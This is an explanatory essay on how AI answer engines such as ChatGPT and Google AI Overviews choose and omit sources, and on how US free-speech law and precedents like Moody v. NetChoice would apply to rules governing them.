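# Legal models for AI assistants that decide what users see

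## What an answer engine decides and what the three legal models ask of it

An answer engine is an online service in which a language model writes a reply to the user's query, usually from web pages that the service has just retrieved. OpenAI's ChatGPT works this way when it searches the web, as do Perplexity and Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above Google's ordinary search results. More than two billion people see AI Overviews, according to Google figures cited in *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026).

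The operator of an answer engine, the company that runs it and sets its rules, strongly influences which facts, websites and products users see. The law already has models for businesses through which people get information. A newspaper chooses what it prints, a telephone company connects everyone, and a lawyer serves the client. These models conflict on whether an operator may leave out a website or recommend its own product first.

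Testing any of this first requires definitions of "amplify" and "omit". An answer engine amplifies something when it states, ranks, cites or recommends it more prominently than a specified baseline would. It omits something when it leaves out what that baseline would have included. The baseline has to be specified because every answer leaves out nearly all of the web.

### One question, step by step

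*What Drives AI Citations?* (Chen and Koudas, 2026) gives the closest view of what happens when a household asks ChatGPT which home internet provider to choose. Chen and Koudas sent 651 questions about American home internet to ChatGPT's and Gemini's models through the companies' programming interfaces. For ChatGPT, they logged the searches the model wrote, the pages that came back and the pages it cited. Because they used small models and commercial questions, their percentages are a better guide to how models search and cite than to how any consumer app behaves.

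The choice of assistant comes before the user's question. A side button or wake word opens one assistant and none of its rivals, as Srinivasan points out in a blog post on "assistant neutrality". The maker of the phone, browser or operating system controls that trigger.

The engine then either searches the web or answers from what the model learned in training. OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT* says that ChatGPT may search automatically when a question would benefit from current information, and the user can also request a search. An answer from training favours companies that were well known when the operator trained the model, and it tends to have no links. Of the ChatGPT answers that Chen and Koudas collected over 90 days, 30.8% cited no sources.

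If the engine does search, the model first rewrites the question. ChatGPT split each question into about four keyword queries, and 28% of those queries contained a brand that the user had not named. If the model would have recommended a brand without searching, ChatGPT included it in its queries in 67% of cases, against 11% otherwise. A small provider can therefore be at a disadvantage before the engine reads any pages. The user has some influence over the rewriting, and the operator controls the rest. OpenAI explains that the rewriting may draw on approximate location and saved memories, so a vegan in San Francisco who asks about nearby restaurants may get a search for vegan ones.

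Websites can keep their content out at the retrieval stage, but they cannot ensure that it appears. A site that wants to appear in ChatGPT's results must allow OpenAI's crawler, though OpenAI does not guarantee placement. Google requires that a page be in its search index and that the site be switched on for AI features in Search Console, its dashboard for site owners. On 3 June 2026, Britain's competition regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority, ordered Google to give publishers effective control over the use of their search content in generative AI. According to Google's *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners*, a site that opts out receives no traffic from the AI features.

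On average, ChatGPT consulted 26 pages per question and cited three. Of the pages it retrieved, 97% were absent from Google's top 50 results for the same queries, although about half came from websites that did appear there. The size of the omission therefore depends on whether ChatGPT's answers are compared with Google's results, from which it omits almost every page, or with the pages it consulted, from which it omits 23 of 26. The gap is smaller for Google's own AI overviews. Google describes its AI features as rooted in its core ranking systems, yet when Xu and colleagues ran 55,393 trending queries in March and April 2026, 29.8% of the domains that the overviews cited did not appear on the first page of results.

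After that, a page's rank matters a great deal. ChatGPT cited 43.8% of the pages that its search placed first and 3.5% of those in places 11 to 20. OpenAI discloses only that it ranks by "multiple factors" meant to surface relevant and reliable information. It also sends some queries to outside search providers, so a company the household never deals with may have some of the control.

The model picks passages from the retrieved pages and composes its text. Chen and Koudas found that, at equal rank, a provider's own page had 1.71 times the odds of being cited, while comparison pages and Reddit threads had about a third of the odds, even though the engine often consulted them. The household's link is therefore more likely to lead to a seller than to a reviewer. To test the effect of brand names, the researchers ran a controlled experiment in which they gave the model product profiles under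 randomly assigned names and told it that the names carried no information. The same profile still reached the top three in 80% of answers under one name and 39% under another. Such a preference can steer a purchase even if nobody at OpenAI chose it.

The links beneath an answer can also fail to support its text. When ChatGPT mentioned brands that the question had not named, 46% of those mentions had no support in any cited page that named the brand. The links also do not record every page the engine read. *Scoring With the Engine* (2026), a review that treats citation as a product of each engine's own choices, summarises a study by Strauss and colleagues of roughly 14,000 search conversations. The study found a substantial gap, varying by model, between the pages an engine apparently visited and those it cited. Engines also choose how many sources to show. ChatGPT cited two pages per answer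 on average, 64% of them on the providers' own sites, whereas Gemini cited ten, 83% of them on third-party sites.

The operator can also withhold the answer. Xu and colleagues saw an overview on 13.7% of their queries, but on only 7.5% of those about politics and 9.6% of those about law and government. Google acknowledges that it withholds overviews on sensitive topics but does not publish its criteria. The researchers interpret the pattern as undisclosed editorial discretion, though phrasing may account for part of it, since full questions triggered an overview 64.7% of the time and other queries 9.5%. Google does not suppress every sensitive subject, as health queries triggered an overview 26.6% of the time. Google says it intervenes differently on health and money, by setting a higher bar for sources and in many cases prompting users to consult an expert. When Google withholds an overview,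 the user still gets links, whereas a chatbot that refuses may leave the user with nothing.

The operator of an answer engine also decides where to place ads, while advertisers supply the message. In *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI promises that ads do not influence answers, that it labels them and sets them apart, and that they will not run near topics such as health or politics. It matches ads to the conversation, past chats and earlier responses to ads. The system that selects ads runs separately from the one that writes replies, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026). That separation protects the text of the answer, but the household may still see a paid listing for one provider directly below a neutral comparison. OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* also describes a test of sponsored agents, which a user can talk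 to after clicking an ad. Google, by contrast, allows ads within its AI Overviews as well as above or below them, according to its *About ads and AI Overviews*. Xu and colleagues found no ads inside the 7,583 overviews they captured, though their trending queries included few shopping searches.

### How a written answer differs from ten links

A page of ten links also amplifies some sources and omits others, but it sets rival sources side by side and lets the user pick which to read. An answer engine makes that choice for the user, restates the material, and can combine several sources into a claim that none of them published. A Munich court relied on this difference in 2026 when it treated an AI Overview as Google's own statement, according to Techdirt's *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims* (2026).

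The difference matters more because people mostly do not go on from the answer to the sources. The best-known evidence is Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links*, published in July 2025. It covers 68,879 distinct Google searches made in March 2025 by 900 American adults from a survey panel, who had installed an app that recorded their browsing. Pew re-ran the searches in April to see which produced an AI summary (18% did), and used the time and address of each person's next page visit to work out what they did after searching.

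| What users did next | Page with an AI summary | Page without one |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked an ordinary search result | 8% of visits | 15% of visits |
| Clicked a source cited in the summary | 1% of visits | – |
| Ended the browsing session | 26% of pages | 16% of pages |

The study's design has two weaknesses. Pew collected the results pages weeks after some of the searches, so the summary it recorded may differ from what the person saw. Questions that trigger a summary may also be ones that people can answer without clicking anyway. Google criticized the study for "a flawed methodology and skewed queryset", according to the trade site PPC Land. Pew's researchers addressed the second weakness in a follow-up, *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026), by controlling for the length and form of each query and for individual habits.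 The gap remained, though they make no causal claim.

The causal evidence comes from a randomised experiment in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026). For two weeks, 1,065 Americans who used Chrome on a desktop computer had a browser extension installed. The extension removed AI Overviews for one randomly chosen group and moved the other results up to fill the space, while a control group saw Google as usual. On searches that triggered an overview, people who saw it made 0.38 clicks on unpaid results per search, 38% fewer than the 0.61 made by people for whom it was removed. PPC Land reported that a June 2026 revision put the fall at 39.8% and the rise in searches with no click at all at 34.5%. Clicks on ads did not change, and neither did people's ratings of the search experience, so the experiment found no measurable benefit to users that would offset the lost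 visits.

Agarwal and Sen later wrote that links inside the overviews drew only about 8% of all clicks in the experiment. On a phone, the overview may hide its sources until the user taps "Show more", according to Chapekis and colleagues. If a fact is missing from the answer, few users will find it by following a citation. A rule that requires links will help diligent readers and bring publishers some traffic, but the operator will keep most of its influence over the household's choice.

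### Publisher, common carrier, fiduciary

Under the publisher model, the operator has the same legal position as a newspaper. An editor may run a story, cut it or put it on the front page without explaining the choice to the people left out, and the newspaper has no duty to be complete or balanced. In exchange, it is liable for what it prints, including defamatory statements it quotes from others.

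The telephone company is the standard example of a common carrier. It must connect anyone who asks on reasonable terms, and it may not treat callers differently because of what they discuss. It still sets technical standards and, within limits, prices. Because it does not choose the words on the line, it is not held responsible for them. *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) contrasts this with newspapers to explain why internet companies have claimed to be carriers or publishers as it suited them. The model fits an answer engine awkwardly in one respect, because a telephone network can carry every call, but an answer that draws on 26 pages and cites three cannot include every source. Equal treatment would have to mean applying the same selection criteria to every source.

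A fiduciary is someone the law requires to act for another person who relies on them. A lawyer's client, for example, shares confidences and usually cannot judge the quality of the work, so the lawyer owes the client loyalty (not putting the lawyer's own interest or another client's first) and care (competent work). The lawyer has wide freedom to decide what to raise and what to leave out, as long as the judgment serves the client. Third parties can claim much less. Under this model, a website that a loyal assistant ignored would have no complaint unless the omission also harmed the user.

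For the household choosing an internet provider, the models lead to different answers:

| Model | What the answer must include | What it may leave out | What it may not promote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publisher | Nothing in particular | Anything, unless the gap turns a true statement into a false and damaging one | Nothing specific; general law on defamation and deceptive advertising still applies |
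| Common carrier | Eligible sources, chosen by the same criteria for all | Material that fails a neutral rule, such as a ban on spam | The operator's own service, or a favoured source, over an equal rival |
| Fiduciary | Facts the household needs for its decision, and any conflict of interest | Whatever does not help this household decide | A provider that pays the operator, over one that suits the household better |

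Operators already use the language of the fiduciary model. OpenAI, for example, describes ChatGPT's answers as "optimized based on what's most helpful to you". Describing a product this way does not by itself make a company a fiduciary, although a false description can breach consumer protection law.

### The legal rules behind the models

In the United States, any law based on one of these models must comply with the First Amendment, which forbids laws "abridging the freedom of speech, or of the press". The amendment restricts government at every level but not private companies. In *Manhattan Community Access Corp. v. Halleck* (2019), the Supreme Court held that producers suspended by a private non-profit that ran public-access television channels in New York could not sue it under the First Amendment. A website that ChatGPT never cites likewise has no First Amendment claim against OpenAI.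 If a statute ordered OpenAI to cite the site, the company could raise a free-speech defence, which would succeed only if its selection of sources or ChatGPT's text counts as protected speech.

If it does count as speech, the outcome depends largely on which test the court applies. Strict scrutiny governs laws that single out speech for its subject or message. The government must prove that such a law serves a compelling interest and restricts no more speech than necessary, which it rarely manages to do. A ban on answers that criticise a candidate would face this test. Intermediate scrutiny governs rules that affect speech regardless of its content, such as a limit on the volume of concerts in a park. These rules survive if they advance an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech and do not burden substantially more speech than necessary. Restrictions on truthful advertising face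 a test of similar strength. Ordinary business regulation that does not burden speech needs only a rational basis, which nearly every law has. Much litigation is therefore about which test applies. For example, a regulator would see a ban on self-preferencing, where the operator gives its own products better placement than rivals', as competition law, while the operator would see it as control of content.

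The First Amendment also limits the government's power to order people to speak, which lawyers call compelled speech. In *West Virginia State Board of Education v. Barnette* (1943) the Supreme Court held that a state could not make schoolchildren salute the flag. Compelled speech also includes being ordered to carry someone else's message, so a duty to include a government health notice in every answer would raise the issue, and a duty to present sources that the operator would have left out might too. Courts are more lenient when the state makes a business disclose plain facts about what it sells. Under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985) a requirement to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about a service can stand if it reasonably relates to preventing deception and is not unduly burdensome. A duty to label paid placements fits that description well.

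Liability for harmful statements follows separate distinctions that grew out of defamation law. A publisher helps choose or shape the words and is liable for them much as the author is. A distributor, such as a bookshop, passes on finished works and is liable only if it knew or had reason to know of the defamatory content. A host stores and displays what its users upload, and American courts at first had trouble classifying it. In 1991 a federal court treated the online service CompuServe as a distributor because it did not review what appeared in its forums. Four years later a New York court treated a competitor, Prodigy, as a publisher because it screened messages. Under these rulings, a company took on more liability by screening content than by leaving it unreviewed.

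Congress removed that penalty with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996. Under its central sentence, no provider or user of an online service "shall be treated as the publisher or speaker" of information that comes from "another information content provider". A companion clause protects services that remove, in good faith, material they consider objectionable. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), a federal appeals court read the central sentence to bar distributor liability too, so a host generally keeps its protection even after receiving a complaint. Section 230 does not protect against federal criminal charges or intellectual property claims.

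The statute's reach depends on the word "another". It defines an information content provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing information. When a search page shows a newspaper's headline and a line from its article, the newspaper is that provider. When a language model writes that an internet company overcharges its customers, and no linked page contains the claim, it is much harder to identify a provider other than the operator.

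## Establishing what the state may require of someone who selects and arranges speech

The First Amendment gives private speakers an editorial right, the freedom to choose, order and exclude the material they present. American courts worked out its limits in disputes about newspapers, cable systems and a parade. In *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court drew a test from those disputes for laws that make one party carry another's speech. Such a law raises a First Amendment problem only if the party made to carry the speech is expressing something of its own and the law would alter or disrupt that expression. If so, a court asks why the government wants the change. Improving the balance of opinion is not a valid reason, but protecting competition can be.

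### The cases behind the test

In 1972 the *Miami Herald* printed editorials against Pat Tornillo, a candidate for the Florida legislature. A state statute entitled candidates attacked by a newspaper to a free and equally prominent reply, and Tornillo demanded one. In *Miami Herald Publishing Co. v. Tornillo* (1974), the Supreme Court unanimously sided with the newspaper. It reasoned that printing a reply would take money and space, and that editors might avoid controversy to escape the duty. The Court added that the statute would fail even if compliance cost nothing, because it intruded on the editors' choice of what to print. The operator of an AI assistant could rely on this last reason, even though adding a sentence to an answer costs it almost nothing.

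The editorial right also covers companies outside the news business. Pacific Gas and Electric, a California utility, sent customers a newsletter in its billing envelopes, and the state's regulator ordered the company to include material from a consumer group that disagreed with it. In *Pacific Gas & Electric Co. v. Public Utilities Commission* (1986), the Court struck down the order. The state's interest in offering the public more views did not justify forcing the company to alter its own message by carrying speech it opposed.

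In *Hurley v. Irish-American Gay, Lesbian and Bisexual Group of Boston* (1995), the organisers of Boston's St Patrick's Day parade had admitted nearly every applicant but refused a gay and lesbian group that wanted to march under its own banner. Massachusetts courts ordered them to admit it. The Supreme Court reversed unanimously, because every contingent affects what a parade communicates. The organisers had the right to exclude a contingent even though they were lenient and had no single clear message. By the same reasoning, an operator that cites all kinds of websites could still refuse to cite a few.

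The state won two cases in which the host was not expressing anything. *PruneYard Shopping Center v. Robins* (1980) upheld a California rule that let the public hand out pamphlets in a shopping mall. The owner did not claim that the mall expressed a message, or even object to what the pamphlets said. In *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006), law schools wanted to keep military recruiters off campus to protest the armed forces' policy on gay service members. The Court held that a school does not speak when it hosts job interviews, so Congress could require equal access for the military. The case would have been different if Congress had regulated what happened in the classroom. A company can likewise have a strong free-speech claim for one function and a weak one for another. An assistant's directory of outside apps that users can connect to it looks more like hosting job interviews than its written answers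 do.

The state can also win when the host is expressing something. *Red Lion Broadcasting Co. v. FCC* (1969) arose from a radio broadcast that attacked the author Fred Cook. The Federal Communications Commission, which licenses American broadcasters, ordered the station to give Cook free time to reply. The Court upheld the order five years before it rejected a similar duty for newspapers. It reasoned that the airwaves have room for only so many stations, so the government may require those with licences to share. The Court later declined to apply that argument to cable television or the internet. Anyone who relied on *Red Lion* to regulate an answer engine would need to show a comparable physical shortage, not just a large market share.

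*Turner Broadcasting System v. FCC* is more useful to a regulator. A 1992 statute required cable operators to set aside some of their channels for local broadcast stations. The Court had no doubt that choosing channels was expression, but in 1994 it called for only intermediate scrutiny because the duty did not depend on what the stations broadcast. In 1997 it upheld the statute five to four. Congress wanted local broadcasting to survive for households without cable, and cable operators controlled the wire into subscribers' homes. In *Hurley* and again in *Moody*, the Court explained *Turner* as a case about competition. A law can therefore require a company to carry its rivals so that they stay in business, even where a requirement to carry opposing opinions would fail.

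### What *Moody* held and what it left open

In 2021 Florida and Texas passed laws to stop what their governors described as social media companies silencing conservatives. Texas barred platforms with more than 50 million monthly users from removing, demoting or otherwise disadvantaging posts because of their viewpoint. Florida's law covered companies with over $100 million in revenue or 100 million monthly users. It barred them from demoting posts by or about political candidates, from acting against a "journalistic enterprise" because of what it published, and from applying their own rules inconsistently. Both states also required platforms to tell users why they had removed their posts.

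Neither legislature had answer engines in mind, but the definitions in these laws matter to anyone who borrows from them. Florida defined a social media platform to include any "Internet search engine" above a certain size, so a large answer engine could be covered. The Texas law covered services that exist mainly for users to post messages and excluded those whose content the provider selects in advance, so it probably wouldn't cover an answer engine.

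NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Facebook and YouTube, and a second industry group challenged both laws on their face, asking the courts to strike them down in all their applications. The federal appeals court for Florida kept most of that state's law blocked. The federal appeals court for Texas held that content moderation is "not speech." The U.S. Supreme Court set aside both judgments in July 2024 and sent the cases back. A challenge to a whole law requires a court to work out everything the law covers and compare its unconstitutional applications with its lawful ones, and neither appeals court had done this.

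The majority also gave the lower courts guidance on one application, the main feeds of Facebook and YouTube. Each company has written rules for removing, labeling or demoting posts. The majority explained that when a company uses those rules to decide what its feed displays and in what order, it makes expressive choices that the First Amendment protects. Texas was therefore unlikely to succeed in enforcing its viewpoint rule against those feeds. The majority did not decide between strict and intermediate scrutiny, because the Texas law would fail either. Texas wanted to correct the mix of opinions on the platforms, and a state may not override private editorial choices for that purpose.

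Judges disagree about how firmly this guidance binds other courts. Justice Alito, joined by Justices Thomas and Gorsuch, wrote that the Court held only that the challenge failed as argued, and that the rest was "nonbinding dicta", meaning remarks that later courts may disregard. But five justices joined the whole majority opinion, and Justice Jackson joined its statement of the principles but not their application to Texas. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Florida, in *NetChoice, LLC v. Uthmeier* (2026), treated the guidance as settled law when the Florida case returned to it.

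The majority in *Moody* did not decide how the laws would apply to direct messages, email filters, customer reviews or ride-hailing apps. It also did not rule on the duty to explain removals, beyond noting that such a duty is unlawful if it unduly burdens expression. In a footnote, it set aside feeds whose algorithms respond "solely to how users act online", without any content standards of the platform's own. In a concurrence, Justice Barrett raised a similar doubt about moderation that a company hands over to an AI tool.

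Judges have since disagreed about that footnote. Florida argued that algorithms tuned to users' habits choose nearly everything in a feed, so nobody exercises editorial judgment. In June 2026 the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Florida rejected that argument, reasoning that people write the standards and build them into the algorithms, so the First Amendment covers curation that mixes human judgment and automation. The court added that heavy reliance on engagement might make it easier to justify a regulation. It refused to decide the case without a trial because the facts about the law's full reach were still in dispute, and the case went to a bench trial in September (Atkins, 2026, *Free Speech Fight Over Fla. Social Media Law Goes To Trial*).

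Two months later Edward Davila, a federal judge in California, reached a different conclusion about a law that restricts personalised feeds for children. Meta, YouTube and TikTok asked him to block the law, and he refused. He found that the companies had not yet shown that their personalised feeds were "expressive", since the algorithms only predicted what each user would find interesting. Techdirt's *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment* (2026) attacks the ruling because it would protect a platform's decision to remove a post but not its decision to recommend one.

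An answer engine does both kinds of selection. Google's stricter standards for sources on health and money apply to every user and resemble the written standards in *Moody*. ChatGPT's use of a person's saved memories to search for vegan restaurants is closer to the feeds in California. An operator that wants the strongest constitutional position therefore has a reason to write down its source standards and apply them, and a regulator could then hold it to those standards.

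The Supreme Court's term that ended in summer 2026 did not resolve the disagreement. In *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026), the Court held that Colorado's ban on conversion therapy for minors regulates speech by viewpoint when the state applies it to a counsellor who only talks with clients. The ruling will make it harder for states to defend rules about advice as ordinary professional regulation. The Court also declined to hear Alan Dershowitz's appeal in a defamation suit against CNN, according to Techdirt's *Supreme Court Decides Not To Destroy The First Amendment Just Yet* (2026), which left existing protections for defendants in place.

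### Search results as editorial judgments

The precedents with the most similar facts are suits against search engines. Search King sold advertising on other companies' websites at prices that depended on PageRank, Google's score of a page's importance. After Google lowered Search King's score in 2002, Search King sued Google for interfering with its business. A federal court in Oklahoma dismissed the suit in 2003. The court accepted that Google had lowered the score on purpose, but held that PageRank is an opinion about a site's significance, that nobody can prove such an opinion false, and that the First Amendment protects it.

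In *Langdon v. Google* (2007), the owner of two political websites asked a federal court in Delaware to make Google, Yahoo and Microsoft run his advertisements and rank his sites honestly. The court relied on *Tornillo* and refused, because either order would have compelled the companies to speak.

The fullest reasoning came from a New York case, *Zhang et al v. Baidu.Com Inc. et al* (2014). New York residents who campaign for democracy in China sued Baidu, the Chinese search engine, for blocking articles about the democracy movement from results shown in the United States. Judge Furman dismissed the suit. He reasoned that a search engine has to select relevant material from an enormous amount and arrange it helpfully, and that in doing so it will "inevitably make editorial judgments" (quoted in Steptoe's *Judge Furman Rules That Search Engine Results Are Protected Speech*). Furman saw "a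 strong argument" for protecting search results from most regulation, but he limited his holding to the facts of the case, in which the plaintiffs wanted to hold Baidu liable for choosing which political ideas to promote. He also noted that a dissatisfied user could switch to another search engine with a click, so Baidu lacked a cable operator's control over what reached the home.

*e-ventures Worldwide v. Google* briefly went against this line. The company offered search engine optimisation, which helps websites rank higher without paying the search engine. In 2014 Google removed 231 of its websites as "pure spam". The company alleged a commercial motive. As the law firm Flaster Greenberg summarised it, businesses that rank well without paying have less need to buy Google's ads. In May 2016 Judge Steele let most of the suit proceed (*E-Ventures Worldwide, LLC v. Google, Inc*). Steele agreed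 that page rankings are opinion, but Google had also stated that the sites broke its published guidelines, a factual claim that might be false. Goldman's *Google Must Answer Lawsuit For Manually Removing Websites From Its Search Index* called the analysis nonsensical because it jumbled several First Amendment concepts together.

The ruling stood for nine months, until another judge, Paul Magnuson, gave Google summary judgment in February 2017 on two grounds. First, the sites had broken the guidelines, so whatever Google had said about them was true. Second, and more fundamentally, removing a site was the same kind of decision as a newspaper editor's choice of what to publish. The First Amendment protects such decisions "whether they are fair or unfair, or motivated by profit or altruism", as quoted in *First Amendment Protects Google's De-Indexing of "Pure Spam" Websites* (Goldman, 2017).

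An operator would cite all four cases, but trial courts decided them, so no other court has to follow them. In each case a private party sued over its own treatment, and none tested a statute that a legislature had passed with evidence of harm to competition. The disputed results were also links to other people's pages, so Steele's 2016 distinction still has some force. An operator that publishes its selection criteria and then misstates why it left a site out has made a factual claim, and courts have long let the law punish some false ones.

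### Four kinds of rule

A legislature that wants to change what an answer engine shows can order the operator to include something, forbid it from excluding something, set the order of presentation, or require it to disclose how it chose what to show. The table applies if courts treat the answer as the operator's expression.

| Kind of rule | Example | Closest precedent | Prospects |
|---|---|---|---|
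| Include this | Add a candidate's reply to any critical answer | *Tornillo* and *Pacific Gas*; *Turner* if the aim is competition | Poor for opinions, better for rivals' access |
| Do not exclude that | Never drop a source because of its politics | *Hurley* and *Moody* | Poor |
| Rank in this order | Put official candidate sites first | *Moody*, with *Zhang* on search results | Poor if the order depends on content |
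| Disclose how you chose | Label paid placements | *Zauderer* | Good for plain facts about the service |

Courts treat a rule against exclusion like a duty to include, even though the rule leaves the operator free to choose on other grounds. The Texas law, for example, allowed a platform to remove all posts about Al-Qaeda but not to remove only the favourable ones, and the majority in *Moody* regarded that as a profound change to the platform's choices. Under a ban on excluding sources by viewpoint, an answer engine's operator could not prefer a medical association to an anti-vaccine group on the ground that it believes the association.

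A duty to exclude content raises the same problem. In late July 2026, a federal appeals court blocked a Texas law that required platforms to monitor and filter content (Calvert, 2026, *A Win for Social Media Platforms in Texas*). Rules that limit a service without regard to the message fare better in court. In October 2026, the appeals court for Florida allowed the state to enforce a ban on social media accounts for children under 14. The judges found the law probably content-neutral (White, 2026, *Florida wins key ruling allowing it to enforce a law*). It applied only to platforms that combined algorithms with addictive features, and it did not burden substantially more speech than necessary to protect minors.

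Ranking rules have a drafting problem as well as a constitutional one. Florida prohibited platforms from using algorithms to place candidates' posts above or below other posts, or to make them more or less prominent, in a feed or search results. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Florida observed that a platform could not comply without shutting down, since every post has to appear somewhere. The state replied that it meant chronological order, which the clause on candidates does not mention. The material in a written answer has no natural order, so a ranking rule for answer engines has to specify one.

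The court had similar doubts about Florida's demand for consistency. A platform might apply its rules in thousands of cases, and a jury could later trigger severe penalties by finding two of the decisions inconsistent. The judge thought the clause was probably too vague, at least for some platforms. A law requiring operators to treat sources equally would be easier to defend if it named the forbidden factor, such as payment or common ownership, than if it required consistency in general.

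A ban on self-preferencing could be drafted like the statute in *Turner*. It would depend on who owns the favoured product, as that statute depended on whether a station was a local broadcaster, and its aim would be to keep rivals in the market. The operator would reply that recommending its own product is a statement of opinion, like PageRank. Under *Turner*, the regulator has the stronger argument only if it can show actual harm to competition. The Court sent that case back for more evidence in 1994 before it upheld the statute.

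Courts have accepted disclosure rules more readily than other kinds. Philip Zauderer, an Ohio lawyer, advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might still owe court costs. The Supreme Court let the state require that disclosure under the lenient test for factual and uncontroversial information.

*NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018) set limits on that test. California required licensed pregnancy centres that opposed abortion to post a notice that the state offered free or low-cost abortions. The Court refused to apply the lenient test because the notice concerned the state's services rather than the centres' own, and because abortion is a controversial subject. The state also required unlicensed centres to declare in their advertising that they had no licence. Although this was a fact about the centres themselves, the Court ruled against the requirement too.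 California had shown only a hypothetical need for it, and the 29-word declaration, in as many as 13 languages, would have overwhelmed a short advertisement. A short answer on a phone screen has similarly little room, so a long mandatory warning in every reply would be open to the same objection.

Whether a disclosure rule is upheld can depend on how much it requires. The appeals court that reviewed Florida's law in 2022 thought the state could probably require platforms to publish their standards, announce changes to them and disclose how many people had viewed a post. It thought the state probably could not require a "thorough rationale" for every removal, because platforms make millions of such decisions a day. The Supreme Court has since vacated that ruling, so it is persuasive authority at most, but the distinction is easy to apply to answer engines. If an engine cites three of the 26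 pages it consults, as ChatGPT did on average, explaining every omission would take 23 explanations per question, while publishing the general criteria would take one document.

Even a requirement to publish general reports can violate the First Amendment if it makes the operator take positions on disputed subjects. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court considered a California law that made platforms report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and disinformation. The court held that the law probably compelled companies to reveal their opinions on controversial topics, and it applied strict scrutiny. A regulator would be safer asking an operator how often it cites its own sites than asking what it regards as misinformation.

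### Objections to treating the operator as an editor

Some critics argue that a company with market power should have a weaker editorial right. A reader who dislikes one newspaper can buy another, but a website that Google omits may have no comparable way to reach the public. Case law gives this argument some support. The cable operator's control of the wire was central to *Turner*. In *Lorain Journal Co. v. United States* (1951), the dominant newspaper in an Ohio town refused advertisements from businesses that also advertised on a local radio station. The Court upheld an antitrust order that stopped the boycott, even though it limited the newspaper's choice of what to print. Ohio has gone further, suing to have Google Search declared a common carrier.

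The Court has nonetheless refused to treat size as a reason to take the right away. In *Tornillo*, it spent six pages on the complaint that a few media owners controlled public debate, expressed some sympathy, and still ruled for the newspaper. It also protected Pacific Gas, a monopoly utility. Market power helps the government mainly by giving it a legitimate purpose for regulating. In August 2024 a federal judge found that Google had unlawfully maintained a monopoly in general search, and a remedy aimed at restoring competition can restrict what Google does with its results. The finding would not support an order to balance Google's answers on immigration. It also covers only Google, so a regulator would have to prove separately that a chatbot company holds similar power.

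Others object to the comparison with newspapers itself. In *In NetChoice Cases, Supreme Court Labels a Surprisingly Narrow Class*, EPIC, an American privacy organisation, reads *Moody* as clearly protecting only one activity, the removal or demotion of posts that break a platform's content rules. On this reading, much of what an operator does to select sources would still need its own justification. Chen and Koudas's finding illustrates the difficulty, because a product rose or fell with a randomly assigned brand name even though no editor at OpenAI had formed a view about those brands.

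Justice Alito would require more than the majority does from a company that claims to be an editor. Under his test, as summarised in The Daily Signal's *Supreme Court Gives Ominous Forecast for State Laws Regulating Social Media*, the company must select and edit the material, the resulting compilation must make "some sort of collective point", and the duty to host other speech must impair that point. Operators of AI assistants would have trouble with the second requirement, because they advertise their answers as neutral and helpful. The majority did not adopt the test, and *Hurley* had already held that a compiler needs no narrow message. Still, the three justices who supported the test are a sizeable minority, and the majority's confidence rested on a record of many rules deliberately written by people. Facebook, for example, removed more than 25 million pieces of content as hate speech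 under its standards in one quarter of 2021. An operator without comparable evidence would be asking a court to extend *Moody*.

### Pressure without a rule

Officials can also influence an answer without passing a law. In July 2025 Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, demanded information from Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta after chatbots ranked Donald Trump last among recent presidents on antisemitism. Bailey suggested that the answers might breach the state's consumer protection law. A statute requiring a different ranking would almost certainly fail under *Moody*, but a company may change the answer rather than face an investigation.

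The leading case on such pressure is *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024). The NRA alleged that Maria Vullo, who ran New York's financial regulator, had offered the insurer Lloyd's leniency on unrelated violations if it stopped doing business with the gun group. The Supreme Court held unanimously that these facts, if true, violated the First Amendment. Officials may criticise speech and try to persuade companies to drop it, but they may not coerce a third party into punishing or suppressing it. Courts consider the official's wording and power, whether the company took the message as a threat, and whether the official mentioned consequences. Winning damages is harder, and in July 2025 an appeals court held Vullo immune because the law had not been clear enough when she acted.

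*Murthy v. Missouri* (2024) shows how hard it is for people whose speech is suppressed to sue the government. Two states and five social media users claimed that federal officials had pushed platforms to suppress posts about COVID-19 and elections. The Supreme Court rejected their request for an injunction by six votes to three, without deciding whether the officials had violated the First Amendment. The plaintiffs lacked standing, the right to bring the case, because they could not link particular restrictions on their posts to particular officials or show that such restrictions were likely to happen again. The platforms had their own reasons to moderate and had begun doing so before much of the contact with officials. A website missing from an AI answer would find it even harder to sue, since it usually receives no notice of the omission and cannot tell whether an official, an algorithm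 or the wording of the question caused it.

The federal government can also impose requirements on vendors through its purchasing contracts. On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed the executive order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which directs agencies to buy only language models that are truthful when users ask for facts and that are ideologically neutral. Under the order, neutrality includes not favouring "ideological dogmas" such as diversity, equity and inclusion. Developers may not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's output unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. A vendor can show compliance partly by disclosing the model's system prompt (its standing instructions), specifications and evaluations. The Office of Management and Budget issued guidance in December 2025 and told agencies to update their procurement policies by March 2026.

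The order does not regulate what a company's assistant tells the public. The government may generally decide what it wants to buy, and an agency can specify how a tool for its own staff behaves, much as it specifies the content of a training manual. The Supreme Court set a limit in *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013). Congress had required groups that took federal money to fight AIDS to adopt a policy opposing prostitution, and the Court struck down the condition because it controlled what the groups said outside the funded programme. On that reasoning, a contract that required a neutral model for federal employees would probably be lawful, but one that also made the vendor change its public assistant would not. A vendor may find it cheaper to train one model for both uses, in which case the government's preferences would reach the public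 without any order that a user or a website could challenge.

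## Deciding whether a machine-written answer is protected speech

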